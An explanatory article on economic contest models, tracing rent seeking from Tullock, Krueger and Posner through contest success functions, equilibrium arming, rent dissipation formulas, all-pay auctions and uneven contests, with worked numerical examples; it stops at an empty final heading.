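# Contest models, rent dissipation and the paradox of power in races for future resources

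## What a contest is and where the theory came from

In economics, a contest is a situation in which parties spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize, or their share of it. Lobbying for a subsidy, arms races and lawsuits are all contests. Economists build contest models to work out how much the parties will spend and how much of the prize's value that spending will use up. The theory grew out of an argument about tariffs and monopolies in the 1960s. Since the late 1980s, economists have also applied it to conflicts between parties with no court or government above them.

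### Two claimants and one resource

Suppose two neighbouring states both claim an oil field that neither owns. The field is worth 100, and no court has authority over either state. Each state can buy arms, which have no other use. Its chance of getting the field equals its share of the two states' total arms, so a state with three quarters of the arms has a three-in-four chance.

If neither state arms, each has an even chance of winning a field worth 100, so each expects to gain 50. But a state that buys a single unit of arms for 1 while its neighbour has none is certain to win the field, so the neighbour arms too. The neighbour's best reply to 1 is to buy 9, which gives it a nine in ten chance of winning and an expected gain of 81 after paying for the arms. The first state's best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is a little under 25. When both hold 25, neither gains by changing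 its arms. Against a neighbour with 25, a state expects to gain 24.4 if it holds 20, 24.5 if it holds 30, and 25 if it stays at 25. Each state again has an even chance of winning the field, but after spending 25 on arms it expects to gain only half of what it would if neither had armed.

The example puts numbers on the simplest model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's (2007) survey, *Economics of Conflict*. They treat each side, whether a person, a tribe or a nation, as a single decision-maker, and leave disputes within a side for later. They also stress that the loss occurs even without fighting. The two states may compare arsenals and divide the field accordingly, but they still lose the 50 they spent between them.

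(25, 25) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The two states would both gain by disarming together, but if they agreed to do so, each could then break the agreement and take the whole field by putting 1 unit into arms. An outside authority could solve this by enforcing the agreement. Without one, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, the only meaningful contracts are those the parties can enforce themselves, and they would need arms to do it.

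In the oil-field case, the field is the prize (V) and what each state spends on arms is its fighting effort (F). Fighting effort includes anything that buys relative strength, such as lobbyists, legal fees and faster research. Productive effort (E) is what a party puts into making goods that the parties will then divide. A party's endowment (R) is what it has before it splits its resources between fighting and production. Endowments did not affect the outcome in the oil-field case because each state could afford the 25 it spent on arms.

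### A chance of winning, or a share

The rule that turns arms into oil can mean that one state gets the whole field, with the odds depending on each state's arms. In equilibrium, the winner then has a net gain of 75 and the loser a net loss of 25. The rule can also mean that the states split the field in proportion to their arms, in which case each has a certain net gain of 25.

A chance of winning the whole prize and a guaranteed share of it are very different outcomes, but they can have the same average value. A party is risk-neutral if it cares only about that average, so that a coin flip for 100 and a certain 50 are worth the same to it. Risk-neutral parties spend the same amount in both cases, so one set of formulas can describe both a war for a whole territory and a division of it. Most contest models assume risk neutrality for this reason.

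For people who dislike risk, a chance at an indivisible prize is not equivalent to the corresponding share of it, as Hillman and Long (2017) note in *Rent Seeking*. Garfinkel and Skaperdas count this among the reasons why adversaries might prefer a settlement to a fight. The assumption of risk neutrality looks weakest when the stakes are highest, because a government that would fall if it lost has little reason to judge a gamble by its average outcome.

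### External and internal prizes

The oil field exists regardless of what the two states do. Economists also study contests in which the parties produce the prize themselves, and several results in the theory depend on which kind of prize the contest has.

Without the oil, the same two states can still fight over the grain they grow. Each now has an endowment of 50, which it can turn into arms or grain, one for one, and they divide the total harvest in proportion to their arms. If neither armed, they would grow 100 and get 50 each. In the equilibrium that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive for this case, each state puts 25 into arms and 25 into grain, so the harvest is 50 and each gets 25. Unlike the oil field, which is an external prize, the grain is an internal prize because it comes from the resources the states do not spend on fighting.

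The final figures happen to match those of the oil field, but a state loses less by arming. With an external prize, a state that adds a unit of arms gives up a full unit of its own resources. With an internal prize, it gives up a unit of grain that would have gone partly to the other side. A state that expects a tenth of the harvest therefore loses only a tenth of a unit of grain when it moves a unit from farming to arms, and the smaller the share it expects, the less it loses. Jack Hirshleifer's 1991 model of the "paradox of power", in which the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting, has an internal prize.

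The two kinds of prize also differ in how large they can be. An internal prize can never exceed what the contestants can produce, and it shrinks as they arm. If both put everything into arms, there is nothing left to take. An external prize has no such limit and may be worth many times what the contestants own.

### Tariffs, monopolies and theft

Contest theory grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and the value they lose, called the deadweight loss, goes to nobody. Other customers keep buying at the higher price, but the monopolist gains exactly what they lose, so economists usually treated the extra payment as a transfer that cost society nothing. Monopoly therefore looked almost harmless, because Arnold Harberger had estimated the deadweight loss in American manufacturing at no more than 0.1 percent of gross national product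 (GNP).

Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) starts from the odd observation that studies kept finding tiny costs for practices that economists deplored. Tullock cited Robert Mundell's 1962 warning that, unless somebody re-examined the tools behind these studies, somebody would conclude that economics no longer mattered.

Tullock's answer concerned the transfer. A monopolist's profit is a rent, meaning a payment above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Hillman and Long describe a rent more loosely as a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. If others can compete for the privilege, they will spend resources to get it, and the holder will spend resources to keep it. The cost of a monopoly or a tariff then includes this spending as well as the deadweight loss.

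A theft, for comparison, moves money from the victim to the thief and leaves the total unchanged. But many would-be thieves use time and equipment planning thefts, and most of them come away with nothing. Hillman and Long emphasise that society has lost these resources before anyone knows which thief will succeed.

Tullock had no name for the activity, which Anne Krueger called "rent seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She described how firms competed for licences to import goods into developing countries. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, manufacturers built plant they did not need. Where officials shared licences among all applicants, too many small importers entered the trade. Where officials used their own judgement, businessmen travelled to the capital, paid bribes or hired the officials' relatives. Krueger argued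 that a bribe does more than transfer money, because it moves the contest to the jobs that attract bribes, and people will spend years acquiring the credentials for those jobs.

Her model gives a precise result. Suppose that 100 people with import licences earn 3 each, while farm workers earn 1. The licences then carry rents of 200 in total. People leave the farms to chase licences until the average return to doing so, counting those who fail, has fallen to the farm wage. That happens when 200 extra people have joined the chase, since 300 divided among 300 people is 1 each. The country has lost the farm output of those 200 people, which is worth 200, the full value of the rents. (Krueger adds that the match is exact only if the last farm worker's output stays the same as people leave; otherwise the rents overstate the loss.)

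Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15 percent of Turkey's GNP in 1968. These are rough estimates of the prizes. She did not measure what people spent to win them, and said the figures show a loss only if one believes that people competed for the rents.

Richard Posner, a law professor, also assumed full competition in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974), a working paper that became a journal article the following year. He specified that anyone can try to become a monopolist and that the cost of trying does not rise as more people do it. The expected profit from trying must then be zero. If ten risk-neutral firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner makes a profit of $900,000, but the ten firms together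 have spent the whole million. Posner thought economists might have overlooked this cost because most of it is spent on lobbying campaigns and applications that fail.

Posner then reworked Harberger's estimate of the cost of monopoly. On Harberger's assumptions, monopoly profits were about 33 times the deadweight loss, so counting both raised the cost from 0.1 to about 3.4 percent of GNP. Posner did not trust the result, because Harberger had identified monopolies by their high rates of return. If firms spend their monopoly profits on getting the monopoly, their returns should look ordinary.

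American airlines seemed to fit this account. Regulators kept fares well above the competitive level, yet the airlines earned no more than a normal return, because they spent the margin on better service to compete for passengers. Posner conceded that passengers got some benefit from the service, so the spending was not entirely wasted. In any contest, rent dissipation (total spending as a fraction of the prize) measures the social loss only if the spending produces nothing else of value.

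All three of these works assumed full dissipation, as Hillman and Long point out, and the oil-field case shows how much this assumption matters. There the two states spent half the prize between them, since no third claimant could enter and spend the rest. Tullock came to doubt that contestants usually spend the whole rent, because the observable lobbying looked small next to the privileges on offer. In 1980 he published an explicit model in which each contestant's chance of winning depends on its spending relative to the others', so the degree of dissipation could be calculated.

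### From lobbying to conflict

In the early work on rent seeking, a government creates the privilege, decides who gets it and protects the winner afterwards. It can also reduce the money wasted on the contest. Posner favoured auctioning television licences for this reason. The winning bid goes to the public, whereas the money that applicants spend on hearings is lost.

When two states claim the same oil field, there is nobody to run an auction for it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit Trygve Haavelmo, better known for econometrics, with the first model of the choice between producing goods and seizing them. It appeared in 1954, in work on economic development, and had no discernible influence. The subject revived only decades later, when Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up. Hirshleifer published an early version of the guns-and-grain model in 1988, and Stergios Skaperdas gave it a more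 general treatment in 1992.

Much of the mathematics came from models of lobbying, including Tullock's rule for the chance of winning. Hirshleifer and Skaperdas dropped the standard economic assumption that property is secure and contracts hold. They kept the assumption of self-interest, reasoning that a purely self-interested party would use force whenever it gained by doing so. They also made the size of the prize depend on what the parties produce. In lobbying, the policy sets the value of the privilege being sought, but parties without secure property can lose whatever they make, so when they decide how much to produce, they also decide how much there will be to fight over.

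### Resources that nobody owns yet

Future resources are resources that no one yet owns or can reach. How they are divided may depend on the parties' relative strength when the resources become available. Possible examples are minerals on the Moon and the market for a product that no one has yet made.

Spending on such a prize can start long before the prize exists. In Krueger's account, manufacturers built factories that sat idle because the next round of licences would go to those with capacity. Posner remarked that if the airlines had foreseen the floor under fares, they would have used up the expected profits competing for a place in the industry. Hillman and Long note that people waste resources on rent seeking as long as they believe rents are available, so even a mistaken belief can lead to spending.

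How much a future resource is worth fighting for depends partly on whether the winner can keep it. Hillman and Long mention models in which the holder of a rent may have to contest it again later, or may lose it when policy changes, so the prize is worth less than its full value over time. Contestants can also affect the size of the prize. The minerals are on the Moon regardless, but if a country has to choose between building rockets to reach them and building weapons to claim them, that choice will affect how much there is to divide.

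The definition also assumes that strength will decide the outcome. If the parties could agree now on how to divide the resource, and could rely on someone to enforce the agreement later, they would gain nothing by building up extra strength.

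## How effort is turned into shares of the prize

The oil-field example assumed that a state with three quarters of the arms has a three-in-four chance of getting the field. But in a real conflict, an army with a slight lead in numbers might win nearly every time, or a beaten state might keep some of the oil because the victor cannot patrol the whole field. The contest success function is economists' term for the rule that turns fighting efforts into chances of winning or shares of the prize. The choice of rule matters because two rivals with no treaty will always arm under some rules but may not arm at all under others.

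### The three main rules

The rule that Tullock used in his 1980 model of lobbying is the ratio form. For two parties with fighting efforts F1 and F2, the first party's chance is

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing p1 by p2 gives (F1/F2)^m, so the odds depend only on the ratio of the two efforts and on m, the decisiveness of the contest. At m = 1 the odds equal the ratio of efforts, as in the oil-field case. At m = 2 a party with twice its rival's effort has odds of four to one. As m falls towards zero, the contest approaches a coin toss.

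As m grows without bound, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the side with the higher effort takes the whole prize, however small its lead. A tie gives each side an even chance, and the loser does not recover its effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the Lanchester equations, a standard mathematical model of combat, likewise imply that the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, is certain to win.

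Hirshleifer's paper proposed the difference form as an alternative:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

Here the odds are exp(k(F1 − F2)), so they depend on the gap between the efforts. The constant k sets how strongly effort affects the odds, as m does in the ratio form. At k = 0.04, each extra unit of lead raises the odds by about 4 percent, however large the two efforts are. The graph of p1 against F1 is the S-shaped logistic curve. As k grows without bound, this form also becomes the all-pay auction.

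The table shows the first party's chance of winning under each rule for efforts of 60 and 40, for the same efforts multiplied by ten, and for the same efforts with 500 added to each.

| Rule | 60 against 40 | 600 against 400 | 560 against 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.505 |
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.509 |
| Ratio form, m = 3 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
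| All-pay auction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 0.690 | 0.9997 | 0.690 |

All of these rules treat the two sides alike, but economists can adjust them for a side with a built-in advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give each side's effort a weight, so that a defender with a weight of 0.6 against an attacker's 0.4 wins six times in ten when their efforts are equal. They also describe a version that adds a constant to the denominator, which leaves some probability that nobody wins, as when no firm in a research race makes the discovery.

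### The assumptions behind each rule

Economists first used these formulas because they were convenient. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which general assumptions, or axioms, lead to them. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, lists five that the ratio and difference forms share:

- Any party that makes an effort has some chance of winning.
- More effort raises a party's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
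- Only efforts matter, so two parties that swapped efforts would swap chances.
- The chances of those who take part do not depend on the efforts of those who stay out.
- If one party drops out, the odds between any two of the others stay as they were.

Together, these assumptions mean that each effort F has a score f(F), and that a party's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The all-pay auction violates the first assumption, because the party with the lower effort has no chance of winning.

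The form of the score depends on one more assumption. Suppose that multiplying every effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. Doubling an effort must then multiply its score by the same factor whether the effort was 1 or 1,000, and the same must hold for every other multiple. Among increasing functions, only the powers F^m behave this way, and they give the ratio form. Suppose instead that adding the same amount to every effort leaves the chances unchanged. Adding 10 units must then multiply every score by the same factor. The exponential exp(kF) behaves this way, and it gives the difference form. The last two columns of the table illustrate these two properties.

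Corchón objects that under the difference form, the chances of winning depend on the units used to measure effort. If two parties spend 60 and 40 dollars, the first has a 69 percent chance of winning at k = 0.04, but if the same sums are entered as 6,000 and 4,000 cents, it is almost certain to win. Changing k along with the currency unit fixes this. The objection is harder to answer when the scale of the contest changes, since the form gives an army of 10,020 tanks facing 10,000 the same chance of winning as an army of 20 facing none.

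The ratio form has its own difficulty when efforts are very small. If only ratios count, shrinking both armies in proportion towards nothing never makes the contest closer, and one rifle against none is as lopsided as a whole army against none. Corchón notes that a rule with this property must therefore be discontinuous at the point where nobody makes any effort, unless effort makes no difference anywhere.

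The fifth assumption is open to doubt for both forms when there are three or more contestants. Corchón's counterexample is a league of three teams that play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 wins one match against Team 2 and draws the other, taking four points to Team 2's one. Team 2 beats Team 3 twice. Team 1 and Team 3 are equally likely to win both of their matches with each other. If Team 1 wins them, it wins the league with 10 points to Team 2's 7. If Team 3 wins them, Team 2 wins the league with 7 points to Team 3's 6 and Team 1's 4. Teams 1 and 2 therefore have even chances of winning the league. Without Team 3, however, Team 1 would be certain to win, even though neither it nor Team 2 had changed its effort.

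### Luck as the source of the rules

The same formulas also follow from assumptions about luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that if the random amounts follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance of winning takes exactly the difference form. The more familiar normal distribution gives the probit form, which is similar but has no simple formula.

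The ratio form arises when luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, trace this derivation from m = 1 to all values of m, where a higher m means less noise. They also note that the two forms differ only by a logarithm. The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

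Which rule suits a conflict can depend on whether the effect of luck grows with the size of the forces. The ratio form requires that it does, as when storms sink a tenth of any fleet. If storms instead sink about ten ships from a fleet of any size, the effect of luck stays constant as fleets grow, which is what the difference form requires.

A separate argument supports using the ratio form for research races. Jia and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for independent trials of new designs, and the firm with the best design wins the patent. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials, which is the ratio form with m = 1. This result depends on the firms drawing their trials from the same pool of possibilities, and it would fail if one firm's earlier successes made its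 later trials better.

The right rule can also depend on whether one is describing a single battle or a whole war. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models a war as a tug-of-war made up of battles, each of which is an all-pay auction won by the side that makes the bigger effort. He offers the model as a rationale for using the ratio form to describe the war as a whole.

### When neither side arms

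Hirshleifer's main complaint about the ratio form was that it rules out peace. As in the oil-field case, a side that buys even the smallest amount of arms against an unarmed rival gets the whole prize. Mutual disarmament is therefore never a Nash equilibrium, for any positive prize and any value of m.

One side can't give up for good either. If it spends nothing, its rival can cut its own spending almost to zero and still take the whole prize. The side that gave up then gains by arming again, because its rival has only a token force. Hirshleifer called it a crucial flaw that the model rules out both peace and submission, since both occur in the real world.

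Under the difference form, a small increase in effort from equal forces raises a party's share by only k/4 per unit. At k = 0.04, one unit moves the share from 0.50 to 0.51. If the prize is worth V, measured in the same units as effort, the first unit gains the party about V × k/4, which exceeds the effort spent only when V is above 4/k. If V is at or below 4/k, later units are not worthwhile either, because the logistic curve is steepest where the forces are equal. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves more generally that two parties who may value the prize differently both remain unarmed if and only if both valuations are at or below a threshold, which is 4/k for the logistic curve.

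Hirshleifer's first numerical example is exactly at this threshold, with k = 0.04 and V = 100. Both sides spend nothing and each expects to gain 50. If one of them bought 10 units of arms, its chance would rise to 0.599, so it would pay 10 for an extra 9.9 of the prize. In the oil field example, the prize was also worth 100, but under the ratio form with m = 1 each state spent 25 to defend an even chance. In this case, changing the contest success function is enough to eliminate the arms race.

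This kind of peace is fragile because nothing enforces it. It lasts only while the prize is small enough for the value of k. A discovery that doubled the value of the field would end the peace, and so would weapons that doubled k. Ewerhart concludes from his model that advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and that they resolve conflicts less often than they cause them.

### When one side submits

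In Hirshleifer's second example, k is still 0.04, but one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second party makes no effort. The first party's best reply is to raise its effort to 65.8, beyond which another unit of effort would add less than one unit to its expected winnings. The first party's share is then 0.933 and the second's is 0.067. After subtracting effort, the first party expects to gain 307.4 and the second 6.7.

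The second party has no reason to resist. Its valuation is at the threshold of 4/k, so a unit of effort could add at most one unit to its expected winnings, and only if the two forces were equal. Against 65.8 units of arms, its first unit would add only a quarter of a unit. If it matched the 65.8 units, it would have an even chance at a prize worth 100 to it, and so lose 15.8 on average. Under the ratio form with m = 1, by contrast, the first party would exert 64 units of effort and the second 16.

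A party whose valuation is above 4/k may also submit, if its rival values the prize highly enough. However, a range of cases between peace and submission has no stable pair of efforts. Suppose both parties value the prize at 200, again with k = 0.04. If neither is armed, one party gains by buying 44 units. The other's best reply is 88, and the first party's best reply to that is 132. The other then does better to spend nothing, so the first can cut back to 44, and the cycle starts again.

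Hirshleifer noted that an equilibrium still exists in such cases if the parties choose their efforts at random, but he did not work out what it looks like. Ewerhart does, and finds two types. In what he calls insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force while the weaker side randomises, mostly between staying passive and attacking with a larger force. In what he calls war, both sides randomise.

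Some of the contrast between the two forms comes from Hirshleifer's assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. Under the difference form, an extra unit of effort adds the same amount to a side's share whichever side makes it, so if the two sides value the prize differently, the gain from the last unit cannot equal its cost for both. Hirshleifer acknowledged that this rules out too much. If each extra unit costs more than the one before, a stronger and a weaker side can both settle on positive efforts.

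### Telling the forms apart

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit contests under nearly ideal conditions: a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to fit contests where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired or distracted. In those conditions a side with no forces can still keep something, because the victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists.

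This is a good argument against the ratio form, but a weaker one for the logistic curve. Under the difference form, an unarmed side's share depends on the size of the force against it. At k = 0.04, it keeps 6.7 percent of the prize against 65.8 units of arms, but only about 0.03 percent against 200. A mountain valley that no army can reach would protect the same amount of grain against either force. A simpler model of that case would leave the valley's grain out of the prize and use the ratio form for the rest.

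Hirshleifer also examined where extra forces help most. Military writers have long held that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The logistic curve fits this view because it is steepest when the two forces are equal. The ratio form is steepest earlier. At m = 3, against an enemy with 100 units, it is steepest at 79 units, where the chance of winning is one in three. At m = 1 or below, the first unit adds the most. Ewerhart shows more generally that no smooth rule can be steepest at equality if it treats the sides alike and depends only on the ratio of their forces.

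Hirshleifer cited as evidence Trevor Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves were generally steepest a little away from equal forces, which he attributed to the better fighting quality of German units. A steepest point so close to equality counts against a ratio form with low decisiveness. It is much weaker evidence against one with high decisiveness, because at m = 10 the curve is steepest at 98 units against 100, a gap that would be hard to detect in battle records.

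Researchers who estimate contest functions statistically can rarely observe effort directly. Jia and colleagues report that studies of conflict have used casualties or numbers of soldiers instead. Neither captures morale, intelligence or supply, which also affect who wins. The result of a contest can also affect effort. When Jia estimated contest functions from American professional basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also left out games after 31 March, when some teams already knew where they would finish and had little reason to try. Researchers studying wars have no similarly simple way to exclude periods when one side has stopped trying.

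Jia and colleagues conclude that data cannot in practice distinguish the ratio, logistic and probit forms. One study they cite found that the probit form predicted several data sets considerably better than the logistic, but another, a year later, found the logistic more accurate on all six of its data sets. A later survey judged that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. But these comparisons are between the probit and logistic forms, which both depend on differences in effort. The ratio and difference forms should be easier to separate if the data include contests of very different sizes. As the table shows, the two forms give similar chances for 60 against 40 but very different ones for 560 against 540.

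The evidence on lobbying is thinner still. Jia and colleagues discuss estimates and data from wars, sports and laboratory experiments, but give no estimate of a contest function for lobbying. Lobbying ranges from meetings with officials to grass-roots campaigns, which are hard to combine into a single measure of effort. An official who awards a privilege can also sometimes choose the rule for awarding it. Jia and colleagues describe models in which an official who wants to maximize lobbying would pick an all-pay auction with a high minimum bid. An estimate from one government's lobbying contests might therefore be a poor guide to another's, and a worse guide to a conflict in which nobody sets the rules.

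## How much of the prize the contestants spend

In Tullock's 1980 model, the contestants together can spend half the prize, as in the oil-field example, or all of it, as Krueger and Posner assumed. The fraction spent depends on how many contestants there are, how evenly matched they are and how decisive the contest is.

### The formula for identical contestants

Tullock imagined people bidding for a political favour. The highest bidder does not always win, because the politician may have other considerations or be unable to compare the bids exactly. Suppose that n identical, risk-neutral parties compete for an external prize V under the ratio form. The first party's expected gain is

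V × F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m + … + Fn^m) − F1

Now suppose that all the parties make the same effort F, so each has a chance of 1/n, and that one of them raises its effort by 1 percent. Its score, F^m, rises by about m percent. Its chance of winning rises by a smaller percentage, because its own score also counts towards the total in the denominator. The increase comes to about m(n − 1)/n² percentage points. Each percentage point is worth V/100 and the extra effort costs F/100, so the party has no reason to change its effort only if

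F = m(n − 1)V/n²

Adding up all n efforts and dividing by V gives the rent dissipation:

D = m(n − 1)/n

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, two parties spend 25 each, as in the oil field. Ten parties spend only 9 each, but together they spend 90, and each expects a net gain of 1. With two parties and m = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend the value of the whole prize.

| Number of parties | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 |
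|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | formula fails |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | formula fails | formula fails |
| Limit as numbers grow | 50% | 100% | formula fails | formula fails |

At m = 0.5, the parties never spend more than half the prize, however many join. This seems to contradict Posner's argument that free entry drives expected profit to zero, but Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that entry costs should count as well. Suppose that m is still 0.5, the prize is 100 and each party pays 1 to enter. Fifty parties will enter, since each then expects to gain 1.02 before the entry cost, and a fifty-first would reduce that gain to just below 1. The fifty parties spend 49 on the contest and 50 on entry, a total of 99.

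Entry costs also add to the waste when they keep the number of contestants small. At m = 1 and with a prize of 100, an entry cost of 20 limits the contest to two parties, because with a third each would expect only 11.1, less than the cost of entering. The two spend 50 on the contest and 40 on entry. Two states that share the only border with an oil field have no such entry costs, so they lose only half the prize. The number of contestants is therefore a poor guide to the waste unless one also knows why others stayed out.

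### When the formula gives more than the prize

The formula gives total spending above V whenever m exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two parties, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. With two parties, a prize of 100 and m = 3, each would spend 75. Each would have an even chance of winning 100 and would lose 25 on average.

In equilibrium, the parties' total spending cannot exceed the prize. Cornes and Hartley give the general argument. A party can guarantee itself an expected gain of at least zero by making no effort, so no party's expected gain can be negative in equilibrium. The expected gains add up to the prize minus total spending, so that difference cannot be negative either.

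The formula fails because it is derived by checking only small changes in effort. Against a rival spending 75, a party that spends 70 or 80 expects to lose about 25.2, slightly more than the 25 it expects to lose by spending 75. So 75 is the best choice among similar amounts, but spending nothing is better than all of them. Hirshleifer showed that an outcome in which one party gives up is not stable under the ratio form either, so no pair of fixed efforts is stable.

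*The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) recounts how much attention Tullock gave to this apparent over-dissipation, which, if real, would mean that contests could waste more than the prizes were worth. In his 1980 paper, he suggested changing the game to avoid the problem, for instance by having the parties bid in turn or by making m infinite. By 1984 he had accepted that the excess might come from a mathematical solution that was not a true maximum. Over-dissipation still remained a recurring theme in the rent-seeking literature.

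Letting the parties choose their efforts at random solves this problem. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible effort. In equilibrium, every effort that a party might choose must give it the same expected gain, because it would drop any that gave less. Baye and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists for every m above 2 when two parties can spend only whole units of money, and that average total spending never exceeds the prize.

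One of their cases is small enough to solve by hand. The prize is 3, m is 3 and efforts must be whole numbers. In equilibrium, each party spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Total spending averages 2.57, or 86 percent of the prize, while the formula would give 150 percent. But in about 18 percent of contests both parties spend 2, so their total of 4 exceeds the prize.

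Baye and colleagues used their solution to reinterpret an experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, in which pairs of subjects competed for 8 dollars. At m = 1, the formula predicts that each subject will spend 2 dollars, and the average was 2.24. At m = 3, it predicts 6 dollars, but the average was only 3.34, so pairs spent an average of 84 percent of the prize instead of 150 percent. The 84 percent is in line with the mixed-strategy equilibrium, although it had looked like a failure of the theory. The match does not show that the subjects were randomising as the theory requires. The subjects could also add to their spending over a short period, whereas in Tullock's game each party chooses once without seeing the other's choice.

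### The all-pay auction

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, worked out the equilibrium of the all-pay auction, where the biggest spender is certain to win. Fixed efforts cannot be stable, because a party that expects to be outspent should spend nothing, one that expects to win should cut its lead to almost nothing, and one that expects a tie should spend slightly more.

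With two parties and a prize of 100, each picks its effort at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A party that spends 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings equal the 30 it spent. The same holds for any other amount up to 100, so neither party can do better than choosing at random. Each spends 50 on average and expects no net gain.

With more parties, each spends small amounts more often. If there are ten, each spends 1 or less about 60 percent of the time. Average spending per party is V/n, so the total still averages V. At m = 1, two parties spend half the prize, and it takes many to spend nearly all of it. In an all-pay auction, two parties are enough to spend the whole prize on average. Hillman and Samet saw this as a new basis for Krueger's and Posner's practice of treating the rent as a measure of the waste. Their argument does not require free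 entry, but the biggest spender must always win, and the parties must be risk-neutral and value the prize equally.

A minimum bid lowers total spending. Suppose that two parties must each spend at least 20 to take part, and that nobody gets the prize if both stay out. Each stays out 20 percent of the time, and total spending averages 96. With more parties, each stays out more often, and the chance that nobody takes part rises from 4 percent towards 20 percent, so average total spending falls further, towards 80.

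Total spending in the basic auction averages exactly V, but it can be well above or below V in any one contest. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997) calculated in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* that it exceeds V exactly half the time with two parties, and that this proportion falls to about 44 percent as the number of parties grows. In the two-party case, if V is 100, every pair of efforts that totals less than 100, such as 30 and 40, has an equally likely mirror image that totals more, 70 and 60. So if the two sides in a single lobbying battle together spent more than the privilege was worth, this would not show that either had miscalculated.

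### Uneven contests

All of these results are for identical parties. Suppose instead that each unit of the first party's effort counts as λ units of the second's, because of better weapons, better lawyers or an official's favour. The first party's chance at m = 1 is then λF1/(λF1 + F2). The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive the equilibrium, in which both parties spend

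F = λV/(1 + λ)²

The two parties spend the same amount even when their chances of winning differ, provided that both have enough resources. They are competing for the same prize, and a 1 percent increase in effort raises each party's chance of winning by the same amount. For a party with a chance p of winning, the increase is about p(1 − p) percentage points. If one party's chance is 0.75 and the other's is 0.25, this is about 0.1875 percentage points for both.

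The product p(1 − p) is largest when the chances are even, so uneven contests waste less. With a prize of 100 and λ = 3, each party spends 18.75. The stronger party wins three times in four and expects a net gain of 56.25, while the weaker party expects 6.25. At λ = 9, each spends only 9. Cornes and Hartley point out that total spending can be an arbitrarily small part of the prize if the two parties are different enough.

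They also show that this saving disappears in large contests. Suppose two strong parties, each twice as effective as anyone else, compete for a prize of 100. Each spends 25, which counts as 50. A weaker newcomer that spent 1 would have a one in 101 chance of winning, worth slightly less than the 1 it spent, so all the weaker parties stay out. The remaining parties are evenly matched, and as more strong parties join, total spending rises towards the full prize.

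Parties can also differ in how much they want the prize. At m = 1, two equally effective parties spend in proportion to their valuations. If one values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, the first spends 22.2, the second spends 11.1, and the first wins two times in three. Together they spend 33.3, well below the 50 they would spend if both valued the prize at 100.

In an all-pay auction where one party values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, the second party stays out half the time and total spending averages 37.5. If both valued it at 100, total spending would average 100. Hillman and John Riley showed in 1989 that when several parties value the prize differently, only the two with the highest valuations compete, and their combined spending is on average no more than the lower of those two valuations. Full dissipation in an all-pay auction with few parties therefore requires the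 two highest valuations to be equal.

Contestants can spend less without reducing the total loss. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) add to spending the loss when the prize goes to the party that values it less. In the example with valuations of 100 and 50 at m = 1, that party wins one time in three, and each such win loses 50, or 16.7 on average across all contests. With the 33.3 of spending, the total loss is 50, the same as in the even contest.

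If the winner can sell the prize, it will always end up with the party that values it most. But the chance of a sale also gives the other party more to compete for. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe an earlier model in which this extra spending sometimes outweighs the gain from trade. A simple calculation shows how, assuming any sale price is halfway between the two valuations. With valuations of 100 and 50, the price is 75, both parties have 75 at stake, and they spend 37.5 between them. That is the total loss with resale. Without resale, the total loss would be 50, including the expected loss from the prize going to the party that values it less. With valuations of 100 and 10, the price is 55, so the party with little use for the prize now competes hard for it in order to sell it. The two parties spend 27.5 between them, whereas the total loss without resale would be only 17.3.

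### Why lobbying looks cheap

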